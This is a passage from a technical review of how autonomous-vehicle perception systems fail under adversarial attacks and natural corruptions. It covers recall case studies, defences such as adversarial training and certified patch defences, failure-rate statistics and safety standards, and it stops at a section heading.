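Feldman and colleagues also tried 14 flash patterns, seven on each of two sets of lights. The blue set barely affected Faster R-CNN, whose confidence stayed above 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With the red and blue set, confidence fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames, a drop that a test with only the blue lights would have missed.

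A tracker's settings determine whether it keeps track of the car when detection confidence dips. At 1.3 flashes a second, each cycle lasts 0.77 seconds. If confidence stays below the threshold for half of it, a detector running at 20 frames per second misses the car seven or eight times in a row. Apollo's tracker would drop the car after six misses, while Waymo's baseline tracker can keep a well-established track for a second. Feldman and colleagues report that three other trackers didn't compensate for the lights, but their plots show confidence scores, which don't directly show whether a tracker lost the car.

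The experiment shows that emergency lights can make detection unstable, which can lead a detector to miss an object, but not that this happened in the 16 crashes. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detectors or to the crash footage, and they acknowledge that driver distraction was a primary cause. NHTSA told them that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present".

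NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes, including 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. It concludes that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, a defect that led Tesla to issue a recall in December 2023. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with suitable data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Drivers could therefore have prevented many of the crashes, but the figures don't show why the software failed to prevent them.

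### Robotaxi recalls

A robotaxi has no driver to make up for an error. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley, and Waymo recalled the software on 672 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once:

1. The map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road.
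2. The perception software gave the pole a "low damage score".
3. The pole stood in the car's intended path.
4. No other object nearby made the car keep clear.

The car evidently detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it, an error closer to mislabeling an object than to missing one.

A later recall covered collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It affected 1,212 vehicles and followed an investigation that cited 16 reports, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers*. A thin chain returns few LiDAR points, so the perception system could plausibly have missed one, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* gives no cause for the collisions.

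In 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. On 18 May alone, seven of them entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones, which shows how a shared weakness can affect many cars in a short time. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, says that the software failed to recognise the zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, so it is unclear whether perception, planning or both failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, on another Waymo recall that year, describes a car that detected a flooded road and slowed but didn't stop, so the fault was in its response.

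Zoox recalled its software in July because smoke might confuse its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*). Smoke is a natural corruption much like the fog in the benchmarks.

Waymo issued two more recalls in November, days after California barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, which suggests that the June software update had not fully solved that problem. Others had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. In that situation, the car has to interpret the officer's gesture as well as recognise the officer as a pedestrian.

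### What the reports leave out

Companies often don't explain the cause. The recall form has a field for it, but Waymo gave no cause there for the pole, the barriers or the construction zones. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas using driver assistance were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. The cars may have stopped for phantom objects or for something else.

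Many incidents never reach the regulator. Tesla receives automatic data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag. Tesla also told NHTSA about gaps in its data and labelling that may have led to under-reporting of FSD crashes in poor visibility. The fatal crash in that investigation happened in November 2023, but Tesla didn't report it until June 2024. Publicity also distorts complaint counts, since complaints about sudden braking rose around the time of recalls and media coverage. If a car fails to detect an object and the driver brakes in time, there may be no record.

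Neither the Tesla investigations nor the NTSB report attributes a crash to a deliberate attack on perception, and Feldman and colleagues describe the misuse of emergency lights only as a possibility. In two of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that the NTSB lists for Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, a passer-by did vandalise a stopped car. However, the records would probably not reveal an attack on perception, because a laser or projected image leaves nothing at the scene and an owner's complaint would describe its effect as sudden braking or a missed obstacle.

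### Would a worst-case search have predicted these failures?

Critics of adversarial testing argue that pixel changes on the road are random, and that a random change is so unlikely to do as much harm as an optimised one that no amount of driving would produce one that does. Shen and colleagues add that even a real perception error doesn't necessarily cause a collision.

Defenders of adversarial testing, such as Carlini and colleagues, reply that a search quickly exposes weaknesses that rare conditions can also trigger. Ford and colleagues found a mathematical link between errors in random noise and the nearest adversarial error, which gives this argument some support.

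Which side is right probably depends on how many things the search can vary. When Wang and colleagues searched over a few image settings, random tries caused most of the damage that a directed search did. Millions of cars on the road also encounter random combinations of sun angle, fog density and flash pattern, and incident records include some of the worst results. A pixel attack adjusts millions of values per frame, and chance will not produce the same combination. Searches over weather, light and scene layout are therefore more likely than pixel attacks to predict road failures. The pole collision is a good example, because a simulator could vary all four of its conditions.

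The records can't confirm that attacks predict incidents. With so many published attacks and thousands of incidents, some would resemble each other by chance, and these matches are easy to find after the fact. A fair test would rank several driving systems by their worst-case results and then compare their later incidents in the same conditions. Companies rarely publish the data needed for this. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for some of it, including detection distances in fog, smoke and glare and the miles driven in each mode, but that request covers only one manufacturer.

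## Experiments that repair the model and test it again

An attack on a finished model reveals a weakness but usually leaves several possible causes. Researchers can test one by changing the suspected cause, such as the training data or the design, and then repeating both the clean benchmark and the attack. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with the camera detector YOLO in *AdROD*. Adversarial patches on stop signs fooled the original model in 72.8% of images. Training on such patches reduced this to 19.0% but also lowered clean mAP from 56.2 to 53.9 out of 100.

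The clean score matters because a detector that reported objects everywhere would rarely miss a hidden object but would be useless. If the clean score also rises, as it did when Zhang and colleagues added a memory module in ATLAS, the detector may simply have improved in general.

A fair test also needs a new attack computed for the repaired model, because retraining changes the model's weights. A pattern tuned to the old weights may stop working even though equally harmful new patterns exist.

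### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest worst-case loss:

choose the weights of f to minimise the mean, over all (x, y), of the largest L(f(x′), y) for any x′ within the budget around x

The software alternates between the two parts of this "min-max" problem:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
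2. Hold the weights fixed and search for the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most, usually with PGD.
3. Hold the changed images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.
4. Take the next batch and search again, because the model has changed.

Ordinary training runs the model forwards and backwards once per batch. Adding a ten-step PGD search raises this to 11 times per batch, so training takes about 11 times as much computation. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this extra computation with "free" training. This method uses one backward pass to get the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, and it keeps improving the same image change instead of starting a new search for every batch.

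PBCAT trains detectors to resist printed patterns, including large ones. It places a patch at a random position within each object's box, divides the patch into smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also changes every pixel in the image by up to 4 levels out of 255. Doubling the patch size made the detector much less robust, perhaps because the larger patches destroyed too much of each object.

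### Defences for OpenPilot and a sign detector

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several repairs on two models: the openpilot network that estimates the distance to the car ahead, and a YOLOv8 detector trained only on stop signs. Most of the attacks were white-box, and those on openpilot changed only the part of the image that showed the car ahead.

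The table gives the average distance error in metres under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. A positive error means the car ahead seems farther away than it is.

| Defence | Car 0–20 m away | Car 60–80 m away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 |
| Median blur | 25.6 | 2.2 |
| Fewer colour levels | 28.9 | 0.9 |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 5.0 | −21.3 |
| Image repair with a diffusion model | 5.0 | −3.8 |
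| Retraining on FGSM images | 16.8 | 4.0 |
| Retraining on images with random noise | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Retraining on a mixture of four attacks | 5.8 | 1.5 |

Without a defence, a car 15 m ahead could seem to be about 50 m away. Random resizing appears to correct this error but introduces another. When plain random noise is added to images of distant cars, the average error is 0.1 m without resizing and −24.2 m with it. Making a car seem over 20 m too close could trigger unnecessary braking. Positive and negative errors also cancel out in these averages, so individual estimates can be inaccurate even when the average error is near zero.

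The diffusion model, a type of image generator, takes one to two seconds to repair an image. At 60 km/h a car covers 17 to 33 m in that time. Retraining adds no delay on the road, and Chen and colleagues consider it the most practical defence.

For the sign detector, this table shows the share of stop signs found:

| Attack | No defence | Retrained on RP2 signs | Retrained on random noise | Retrained on the mixture |
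|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 63.1% | 54.5% | – | 96.7% |
| FGSM | 61.0% | 60.4% | 93.7% | 95.2% |
| Auto-PGD | 89.3% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 97.6% |
| RP2 | 83.8% | – | 85.6% | 89.0% |

(The paper also gives mAP, but several of its values for retrained models are lower than precision multiplied by recall, which the definition of average precision rules out.)

Training on RP2 signs didn't help against any other attack. Training on the mixture helped against all four, but the mixture contained all four.

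In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training on random noise worked nearly as well as training on real attacks. This is suspicious, because in the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, training on random noise gave almost no protection against an attack computed for the retrained network. Chen and colleagues don't describe computing new attacks for the repaired models, so those models most likely resisted the attacks because the patterns were made for the old weights. Their results therefore give little evidence about how a repaired model would perform against an attacker who can study it.

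### AdROD: a different detector for every frame

AdROD tries to avoid giving the attacker a fixed target. For each frame, a small network turns random numbers into adjustments to YOLO's weights, producing up to ten slightly different detectors. Each detector also receives the image with the pixels shuffled differently within 4 × 4 blocks, and has been trained to read such images. A patch that fools one detector is therefore less likely to fool the rest. If the detectors disagree strongly about a faint object, AdROD treats this as a sign of attack and keeps the object. Training uses only clean images.

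Wu and colleagues consider hiding attacks with patterns that a camera could really see. The attacker may know everything about the defence except the random numbers. In the main comparison, however, the attacker designed every patch against the undefended YOLO:

| Target of the attack | Undefended | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (SysAdv) | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
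| Stop sign (FTE) | 85.1% | 18.7% | 21.8% |
| Person (rectangular patch) | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Traffic light (wide patch) | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car (patch in a fixed place) | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

Adversarial training on stop signs protected stop signs well, cars and traffic lights partly, and people hardly at all. AdROD worked about equally well for every target, and its mAP on clean images was 54.1.

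Wu and colleagues also removed parts of AdROD to test why it works. SysAdv succeeded in 61.3% of images with varied weights alone, 49.8% with shuffling alone, and 19.5% with both. Shuffling the pixels for an ordinary YOLO not trained on shuffled pixels raised the attack's success to 83.4%, so the benefit doesn't come from scrambling the patch alone.

Running ten detectors takes about 13 times as long as running one, which left 5.4 frames per second on a small onboard computer. A second version runs a single detector until a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames, then starts the others. It averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack. But if a patch hides the sign from the moment it comes into view, the system never tracks the sign, so the other detectors never start.

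In an outdoor test by AdROD's developers, an attack with a printed patch succeeded in 2.5% of frames against the full version of AdROD and 5.8% against the faster version. In a vehicle security challenge run by others, with a different camera and a car driving at 20 km/h, the attack succeeded in 22% to 35% of frames. The undefended detector failed in 72% to 76% of frames in that challenge, so AdROD still helped considerably, but much less than you would expect from the first test.

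### AD²: raising the alarm

A system can also try to recognise an attack and switch to a safe mode. Sahu and colleagues trained their AD² detector to recognise attacks on end-to-end driving models. It compares the views of three overlapping cameras and two successive frames, then labels the images as normal or as one of three attacks: blur, coloured strips or ghost objects. The training and test images came from different simulated routes. AD² labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, in 0.16 milliseconds each.

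The test used the same three attacks as the training, and the attackers didn't know about the detector. Sahu and colleagues also tried methods that learn only what normal images look like. These recognised blur but could not separate the other two attacks from normal images. This suggests that AD² succeeds by learning the marks of particular attacks, so it may well miss an attack that leaves different marks.

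Zero false alarms in 1,780 normal samples is still consistent with a true rate as high as 0.17% (at 95% confidence, if the samples are independent). At 20 frames per second, that rate would produce a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

### Certified defences against patches

A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a particular input. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) provides one against attacks that use a single patch to hide an object. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and blanks out each side of each line in turn, which makes 120 partial images. It then runs an ordinary detector on each of them. Wherever the patch is, some of these images usually don't contain it, and the attacker can't influence what the detector finds in those.

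ObjectSeeker then merges the boxes from all the images, and the proof has to show that a good box survives the merging. With the default settings, the final output is certain to cover at least this share of the object:

guaranteed share = (0.6 × area of the box − area of the box outside the object) / area of the object

If the detector finds the left half of a pedestrian in a patch-free image, and the box lies entirely on the pedestrian, the guaranteed share is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. To certify the pedestrian, the tester repeats this check for every position the patch could take. The proof covers any pattern the attacker prints, including one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

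The main results are for a square patch that covers 1% of the image. An object counts as certified if at least one box with the right class is guaranteed to overlap it, even slightly. VOC and COCO are general photograph collections. The percentages are shares of all labelled objects, and the detector is set so that, without an attack, it finds 80% of them in VOC and 60% in COCO.

| Dataset | Clean AP, before → after | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object |
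|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 94.3 → 92.9 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | 70.3 → 69.3 | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

Accuracy on clean images drops only slightly, but the guarantee is weak where an attacker would most like to put the patch. On VOC, it covers fewer than a quarter of the objects the detector normally finds. In a small test, two patches of half the size reduced that coverage to 5.1%. The proof doesn't cover changes to the whole image or attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there.

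Setting the patch budget as a share of the image also suits driving poorly. In a nuScenes image, 1% is a square of 120 × 120 pixels. With the camera in the earlier poster example, that square could cover a whole pedestrian about 18 m away or farther, leaving nothing to detect. A 30 cm patch on the pedestrian's jacket would cover only about 0.03% of the image at 18 m. A certificate for a patch of fixed physical size would be more useful and could probably apply to more objects.

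Processing the 120 partial images also makes ObjectSeeker slow. Wu and colleagues found that it took almost 97 times as long as normal, although Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames per second with eight graphics processors and further optimisation.

### How a weak test flatters a defence

When a defence has no proof, the evidence for it is only as strong as the attacks used to test it. A common problem is *gradient masking*, in which the defence hides the gradient that guides the attack but doesn't remove the harmful inputs. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A value of 119 becomes 112, and a tiny change to it has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to search in. But raising the value by one level, to 120, makes the rounded value jump to 128, so the harmful change still exists and the defence has made it 16 times larger.

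An *adaptive attack* takes the defence into account. If the defence uses rounding, the attacker can compute gradients as if the rounding weren't there. If the defence is random, the attacker can average over many random draws, as expectation over transformation averages over viewing conditions.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that adaptive attacks could get past many defences for person detectors. One defence, LGS, smooths areas with abrupt changes between pixels, so the attacker designs a smoother patch. When Wu and colleagues tested a smoother stop-sign patch, LGS no longer reduced its success, but the patch was also weaker on the undefended detector, where its success rate fell from 72.8% to 37.5%. Against LGS, the smooth patch succeeded in 41.4% of images and the original in 52.1%, so smoothing the patch did not help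 the attacker.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences built on complex or random models are relatively robust because such models make attacks hard to optimise. Gradient masking would have the same effect. PAD, which held up best among the defences that look for patches, relies on a large image-segmentation model and takes about 30 seconds per image. Its resistance may be real, or the attack may have had poor gradients.

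AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, makes some of these mistakes less likely. It runs four attacks on each image and keeps the worst result. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, the third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses random search, which needs no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. Chen and colleagues used only Auto-PGD. AutoAttack was made for image classifiers, however, and a fixed set of attacks can't replace one designed for a particular defence.

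Several signs suggest that a search has failed:

- **Damage falls as the budget grows.** FGSM did less harm to BEVFormer at ε = 8 than at ε = 2. In Sahu and colleagues' tests with ghost objects in every fourth frame, TransFuser's driving score rose from 1.1 to 21.6 when ε doubled from 4 to 8, although this could be chance.
- **A search does less damage than random changes.** Chen and colleagues' sign detector found 89.3% of signs under Auto-PGD but only 63.1% in random noise. They suggest that Auto-PGD has little effect on a detector with a single class. Unless the noise had a larger budget, the search simply missed harmful changes that chance had found.
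- **An attack made for another model works better than one made with full access.** This happened with Xie and colleagues' patches for BEVDepth.
- **The attack fails on an undefended model.** *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of image classifiers, used 20-step PGD from three random starting points and kept the worst result for each image. Its ordinary model got none of 10,000 attacked images right, so the test was clearly strong enough to expose a model with no protection.

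AdROD's adaptive tests show the last of these signs. Wu and colleagues gave the attacker the network that generates the detectors, and optimised a stop-sign patch against the undefended YOLO together with two or ten generated detectors:

| Patch optimised against | Success on undefended YOLO | Success on AdROD |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO only | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| YOLO and 2 generated detectors | 62.1% | 25.7% |
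| YOLO and 10 generated detectors | 22.2% | 15.3% |

An attacker who knows more can still use the old patch, so the worst case remains at least 19.5%. The ten-detector patch did worse than that and mostly failed even on the undefended YOLO, one of the models it was meant to fool. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that AdROD makes good patches hard to find. Good patches were hard to find in their search, but the strongest result, 25.7%, is only a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

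### Which repairs carry over

The best evidence that adversarial training can protect against unfamiliar attacks comes from PBCAT, which trains detectors on small patches and faint noise. Li and colleagues tested it against patterns that cover a person's clothing, including attacks adapted to the defended detector. A Faster R-CNN detector trained this way kept an AP of 60.2 against one kind of clothing and 56.4 against another. The first score was 29.7 points higher than with the best earlier defence. Training on patches alone gave poor protection, so the improvement seems to depend on the faint noise over the whole image.

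Training defences on more varied patches also helps. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch-finding defences on a large collection of patches and tested them on two clothing patterns that were not in it. With one defence, SAC, the AP for people rose from 4.2 to 71.3 on one pattern and from 34.3 to 64.5 on the other. With another, Adyolo, it rose from 18.3 to 22.4 and from 8.2 to 37.5. The study did not re-optimise these patterns against the retrained defences, so the gains show protection against unfamiliar patches but not against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

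Training a model on one kind of attack protects it poorly against others. In *SABER*, Li and colleagues replaced a tenth of BEVDet's training data with frames attacked by PGD at ε = 8 and trained the model for two more rounds. The 3D object they had designed for the original BEVDet still fooled the retrained model. Longer or more varied training might have worked better, but the attack was also at a disadvantage, because they never adjusted the object to the retrained model.

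ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers all patterns within its budget and no others. AdROD generalises to several kinds of object and patch it wasn't trained on, though a stronger adaptive attack could still defeat it. The defences for openpilot and the sign detector, and AD²'s alarm, have so far passed only tests similar to those they were built for. Only SABER repairs a detector that places objects in 3D, so these repairs offer little guidance on how to fix the BEV and LiDAR models that did so badly in the recorded-data tests.

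## Estimating how often such failures occur, and what safety standards ask

A developer who can't fully repair a weakness has to decide whether the car is safe enough to drive with it. That depends on how often the failure occurs in ordinary driving, which an adversarial attack doesn't measure. Statisticians can estimate this frequency in several ways, but all of them require some information about how often the dangerous conditions occur.

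### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which also gives the earlier 0.17% limit on AD²'s false alarms.

The rule is easy to misuse on recorded drives. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, used the 123 scenes in the nuScenes validation set that were recorded in clear weather. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and has 20 LiDAR sweeps per second, which makes 49,200 sweeps in total. If a detector never lost the car ahead in any of them, the limits would be:

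if all sweeps are independent: 3 / 49,200 ≈ 0.006% of sweeps

if only the scenes are independent: 3 / 123 ≈ 2.4% of scenes

Neighbouring sweeps are not independent, because they are only 0.05 seconds apart and show almost the same scene. A common correction divides the number of sweeps by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sweeps per scene and ρ is the correlation between them. Even with a modest correlation of 0.1, the 49,200 sweeps are equivalent to about 1,200 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 0.25%.

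Both of the original limits allow one failure every 14 minutes of driving. If sweeps were independent, each failure would last a single sweep, and a tracker would probably bridge the gap, but if whole scenes succeed or fail together, the detector could lose the car ahead for 20 seconds. Because all the scenes were recorded in clear weather, even a perfect result would set no limit on the failure rate in rain.

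*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a self-driving fleet does no worse would take 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

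These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since a large fleet can cover the smaller distance. Waymo's driverless cars passed 100 million miles in 2025. But the calculation assumes that the system stays the same, and a software update can change the failure rate partway through. The mileage also comes too late for a developer who wants to know the rate before the cars carry passengers.

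### Simulating the dangerous conditions more often

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of trials by simulating rare conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the real probability of a trip x and Q(x) its probability in the simulation. Let fail(x) be 1 if the car fails on that trip and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum, over N simulated trips, of fail(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

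Suppose one trip in 1,000 has dense fog, and the car fails on 10% of foggy trips and on no others. The true failure rate is one in 10,000. An ordinary simulation of 1,000 trips has about a 90% chance of showing no failures. If the tester puts fog in half of the trips instead, the car will fail on about 50 trips. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, which is again one in 10,000. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need around 526,000 trips to be as precise.

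The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of fog. If fog occurs on one trip in 200, the same 50 failures imply a rate five times as high. The estimate also depends on the choice of Q. A clear trip has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, so one unexpected failure in clear weather would raise the estimate from 0.0001 to 0.0021. A condition that the tester never simulates, such as smoke, adds nothing to the estimate, however often it makes the car fail.

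An adversarial attack on pixels is like a simulation that concentrates on a single input. To turn the attack's success into a failure rate, the tester would need the probability that an ordinary camera records that exact pattern, which is practically zero.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to traffic. The simulated cars around the test vehicle learn when a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, is most likely to cause a crash, and the results are weighted to correct for the extra danger. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* says the method cuts evaluation time by several orders of magnitude, and Feng and colleagues report evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. But the method varies other drivers' behaviour, not the sensor data, so its crash rates are of little use for estimating perception errors.

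### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling works best when the tester already knows which conditions are dangerous. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for them. It treats the test as a game in which an algorithm chooses a disturbance at each time step and tries to make the system fail by the most probable route. It needs no access to the system's internals. Delecki and colleagues adapted it to LiDAR perception with this reward:

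- 0 once the perception system has failed
- log p for each step before that, where p is the probability of the chosen disturbance
- a large penalty if the recording ends without a failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the highest total reward is the most likely path to failure. A path that requires three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each has a total probability of 0.001. One that requires five disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of about 0.031, so the algorithm selects it even though it is longer.

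The algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices, simulates where each branch leads, and runs more simulations on branches that have done well.

In a first demonstration, each LiDAR point on one chosen vehicle had a 0.1 probability of disappearing, independently of the others. Each additional missing point therefore made a pattern nine times less likely. The search found a failure that removed 15 points, all in one sweep. The detector then got the vehicle's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the prediction software predicted that it would drive the opposite way. A conventional attack called ISO, which deletes the points that a detector relies on most, removed 112 points and hid the vehicle in every sweep.

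The main experiment added simulated rain to all 123 clear-weather scenes. The rain model removes some points, adds noise to measured distances and creates false reflections. The tested system combined the PointPillars detector, a tracker with a Kalman filter, and a prediction network. A tracking failure meant losing a vehicle or misplacing it by more than 2 m. A prediction failure meant that all five of the network's most confident paths ended more than 15 m from where the vehicle actually went. Failures that also occurred without rain did not count.

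| Search method | Rain | Scenes in which it found a failure | Average observations before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | none | 69.1% | 5.8 |
| Random search | 20–40 mm/h | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 20–40 mm/h | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random search | 5–15 mm/h | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 5–15 mm/h | 31.7% | 8.6 |
| Random search, prediction failures only | 5–15 mm/h | 21.9% | 16.5 |
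| Adaptive stress testing, prediction failures only | 5–15 mm/h | 29.3% | 9.5 |

Adaptive stress testing found failures in 63 scenes in heavy rain, compared with about 31 for random search, and in 39 scenes in lighter rain, compared with about 27. When both tracking and prediction failures counted, every failure was in tracking, because the system lost the vehicle before a wrong prediction could develop. ISO found no prediction failures for a similar reason.

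In one of the prediction failures, the test car was waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left began to drive straight ahead. With the simulated rain, the system predicted that this vehicle would turn right into the test car's lane, which could cause needless hard braking.

The percentages in the table show how often a search found at least one failure in up to 2,000 tries, not how often failures occur on rainy drives. The random search comes closer to measuring that rate. If 2,000 random rain sequences cause no failure in a scene, the rule of three limits the chance of failure in that scene to about 0.15% per sequence. This limit assumes that the rain model is right and that it rains as hard as in the simulation. As described, the reward includes the probability of each random disturbance but not how often rain of 40 mm/h falls where the car drives.

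The probability of the most likely path to failure isn't a failure rate either, because a system may have countless less likely paths whose combined probability is much higher. For a vehicle with 200 points in the first demonstration, for example, the most likely single outcome is that no points disappear, but its probability is less than one in a billion because the rest is spread over an enormous number of other patterns. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki et al., 2024) therefore trains a generative model to produce many different failures in robotic systems. This gives a better picture of the range of failures, though their probabilities still come from the tester's model of the disturbances.

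Delecki and colleagues also report that their rain failures involved much smaller changes to the affected vehicle than ISO's did. For heavy rain, they report that 0.04% of the vehicle's points were removed, which is less than one point on any vehicle with fewer than 2,500 points. Either the unit is wrong, or most of these failures came from noise and false reflections. The comparison with ISO is doubtful until someone resolves this.

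The method is practical, taking about 90 minutes per scene on an ordinary desktop computer. But PointPillars is a weak detector by current standards, and a stronger one might fail in fewer scenes or along less likely paths.

### Nobody can say how often an attacker will try

All these methods need a believable model of how often each condition occurs. For rain, a tester can combine weather records with measurements of how raindrops affect a LiDAR. The corruption benchmarks lack this step. For rare combinations, such as low sun behind smoke, there may be too little data for a reliable estimate.

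For a deliberate attack, the calculation has two parts:

rate of harm = attempts per year × probability of harm per attempt

Physical tests can estimate how often an attack succeeds under particular conditions, as Sato and colleagues did when they measured how often their laser caused pedestrians to be missed. Nobody has a credible estimate of how often attacks occur. Incident records don't help, because they probably wouldn't show that an attack had taken place. Even if they did, past frequencies would be a poor guide, because an attacker, unlike the weather, can look for the conditions in which a detector fails.

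The research literature offers some information about what an attacker would need. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, started from 9,748 search results and ended with 21 papers that showed an attack on a learned model changing how a vehicle behaved. Eighteen concern cars and three concern drones. The taxonomy describes them in 12 categories, including the attacked model, what the attacker must know and be able to do, and the effect on the vehicle. It also separates three levels of access:

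- **From outside:** the attacker changes the road scene or interferes with a sensor.
- **Inside the running system:** the attacker installs malware that alters the model's input.
- **Before deployment:** the attacker tampers with the training data.

Outside attacks need the least access, but most still require full knowledge of the model. Only four of the 21 papers treated the model as a black box. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues add that many papers don't state their threat model clearly, so readers can't judge how feasible the attacks are.

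The taxonomy can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed, because it excludes papers that report no failure of the whole vehicle. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues infer that object detection and tracking are the most vulnerable part of the vehicle because most attacks target them. The number of attacks is weak evidence of vulnerability, since researchers already had many ready-made attacks on image models. The literature search ended in January 2024, so it missed most of the work on vision-language driving models.

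### What the standards and regulations require

The main safety documents mostly require the manufacturer to identify risks, choose suitable tests and justify the conclusion. None of them appears to require a worst-case search on perception software with a set attack budget and a pass mark.

| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | hazards that arise without a fault or an attack | voluntary standard from 2022 |
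| ISO/PAS 8800 | safety of AI in road vehicles | voluntary specification from 2024 |
| UL 4600 | safety arguments for autonomous products | voluntary standard, third edition 2023 |
| UN Regulation 155 | vehicle cybersecurity | in force since 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 | approval of automated driving systems | draft, in its objection period |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | safety of automated driving systems | adopted in June 2026, awaiting national rules |
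| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | approval of fully automated vehicles | in force |
| EU AI Act | AI systems in general | in force since 2024, mostly indirect for vehicles |

ISO 21448 is the safety standard closest to stress testing without an adversary. It covers cases where every part works as designed but the design can't cope, for instance when glare hides a pedestrian from a camera. It requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, including unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Searching over rain, light and road layout would suit this task well. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so it would cover a fence that confuses a stereo camera but not the same pattern projected by an attacker.

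ISO/PAS 8800 extends this approach to learned models. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, both it and UL 4600 emphasise linking a model's errors to failures of the whole vehicle and understanding which inputs matter for safety. UL 4600 is built around a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A stress test can be part of that evidence, but the developer chooses the attack and its strength.

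UN Regulation 155 covers deliberate attacks. It requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and test the protections it has chosen. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. An altered road sign could reasonably count as the same kind of threat. However, whether a manufacturer tests for altered signs depends on its own risk assessment, and the regulation sets no limit on how often a detector may miss them.

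### The new UN rules

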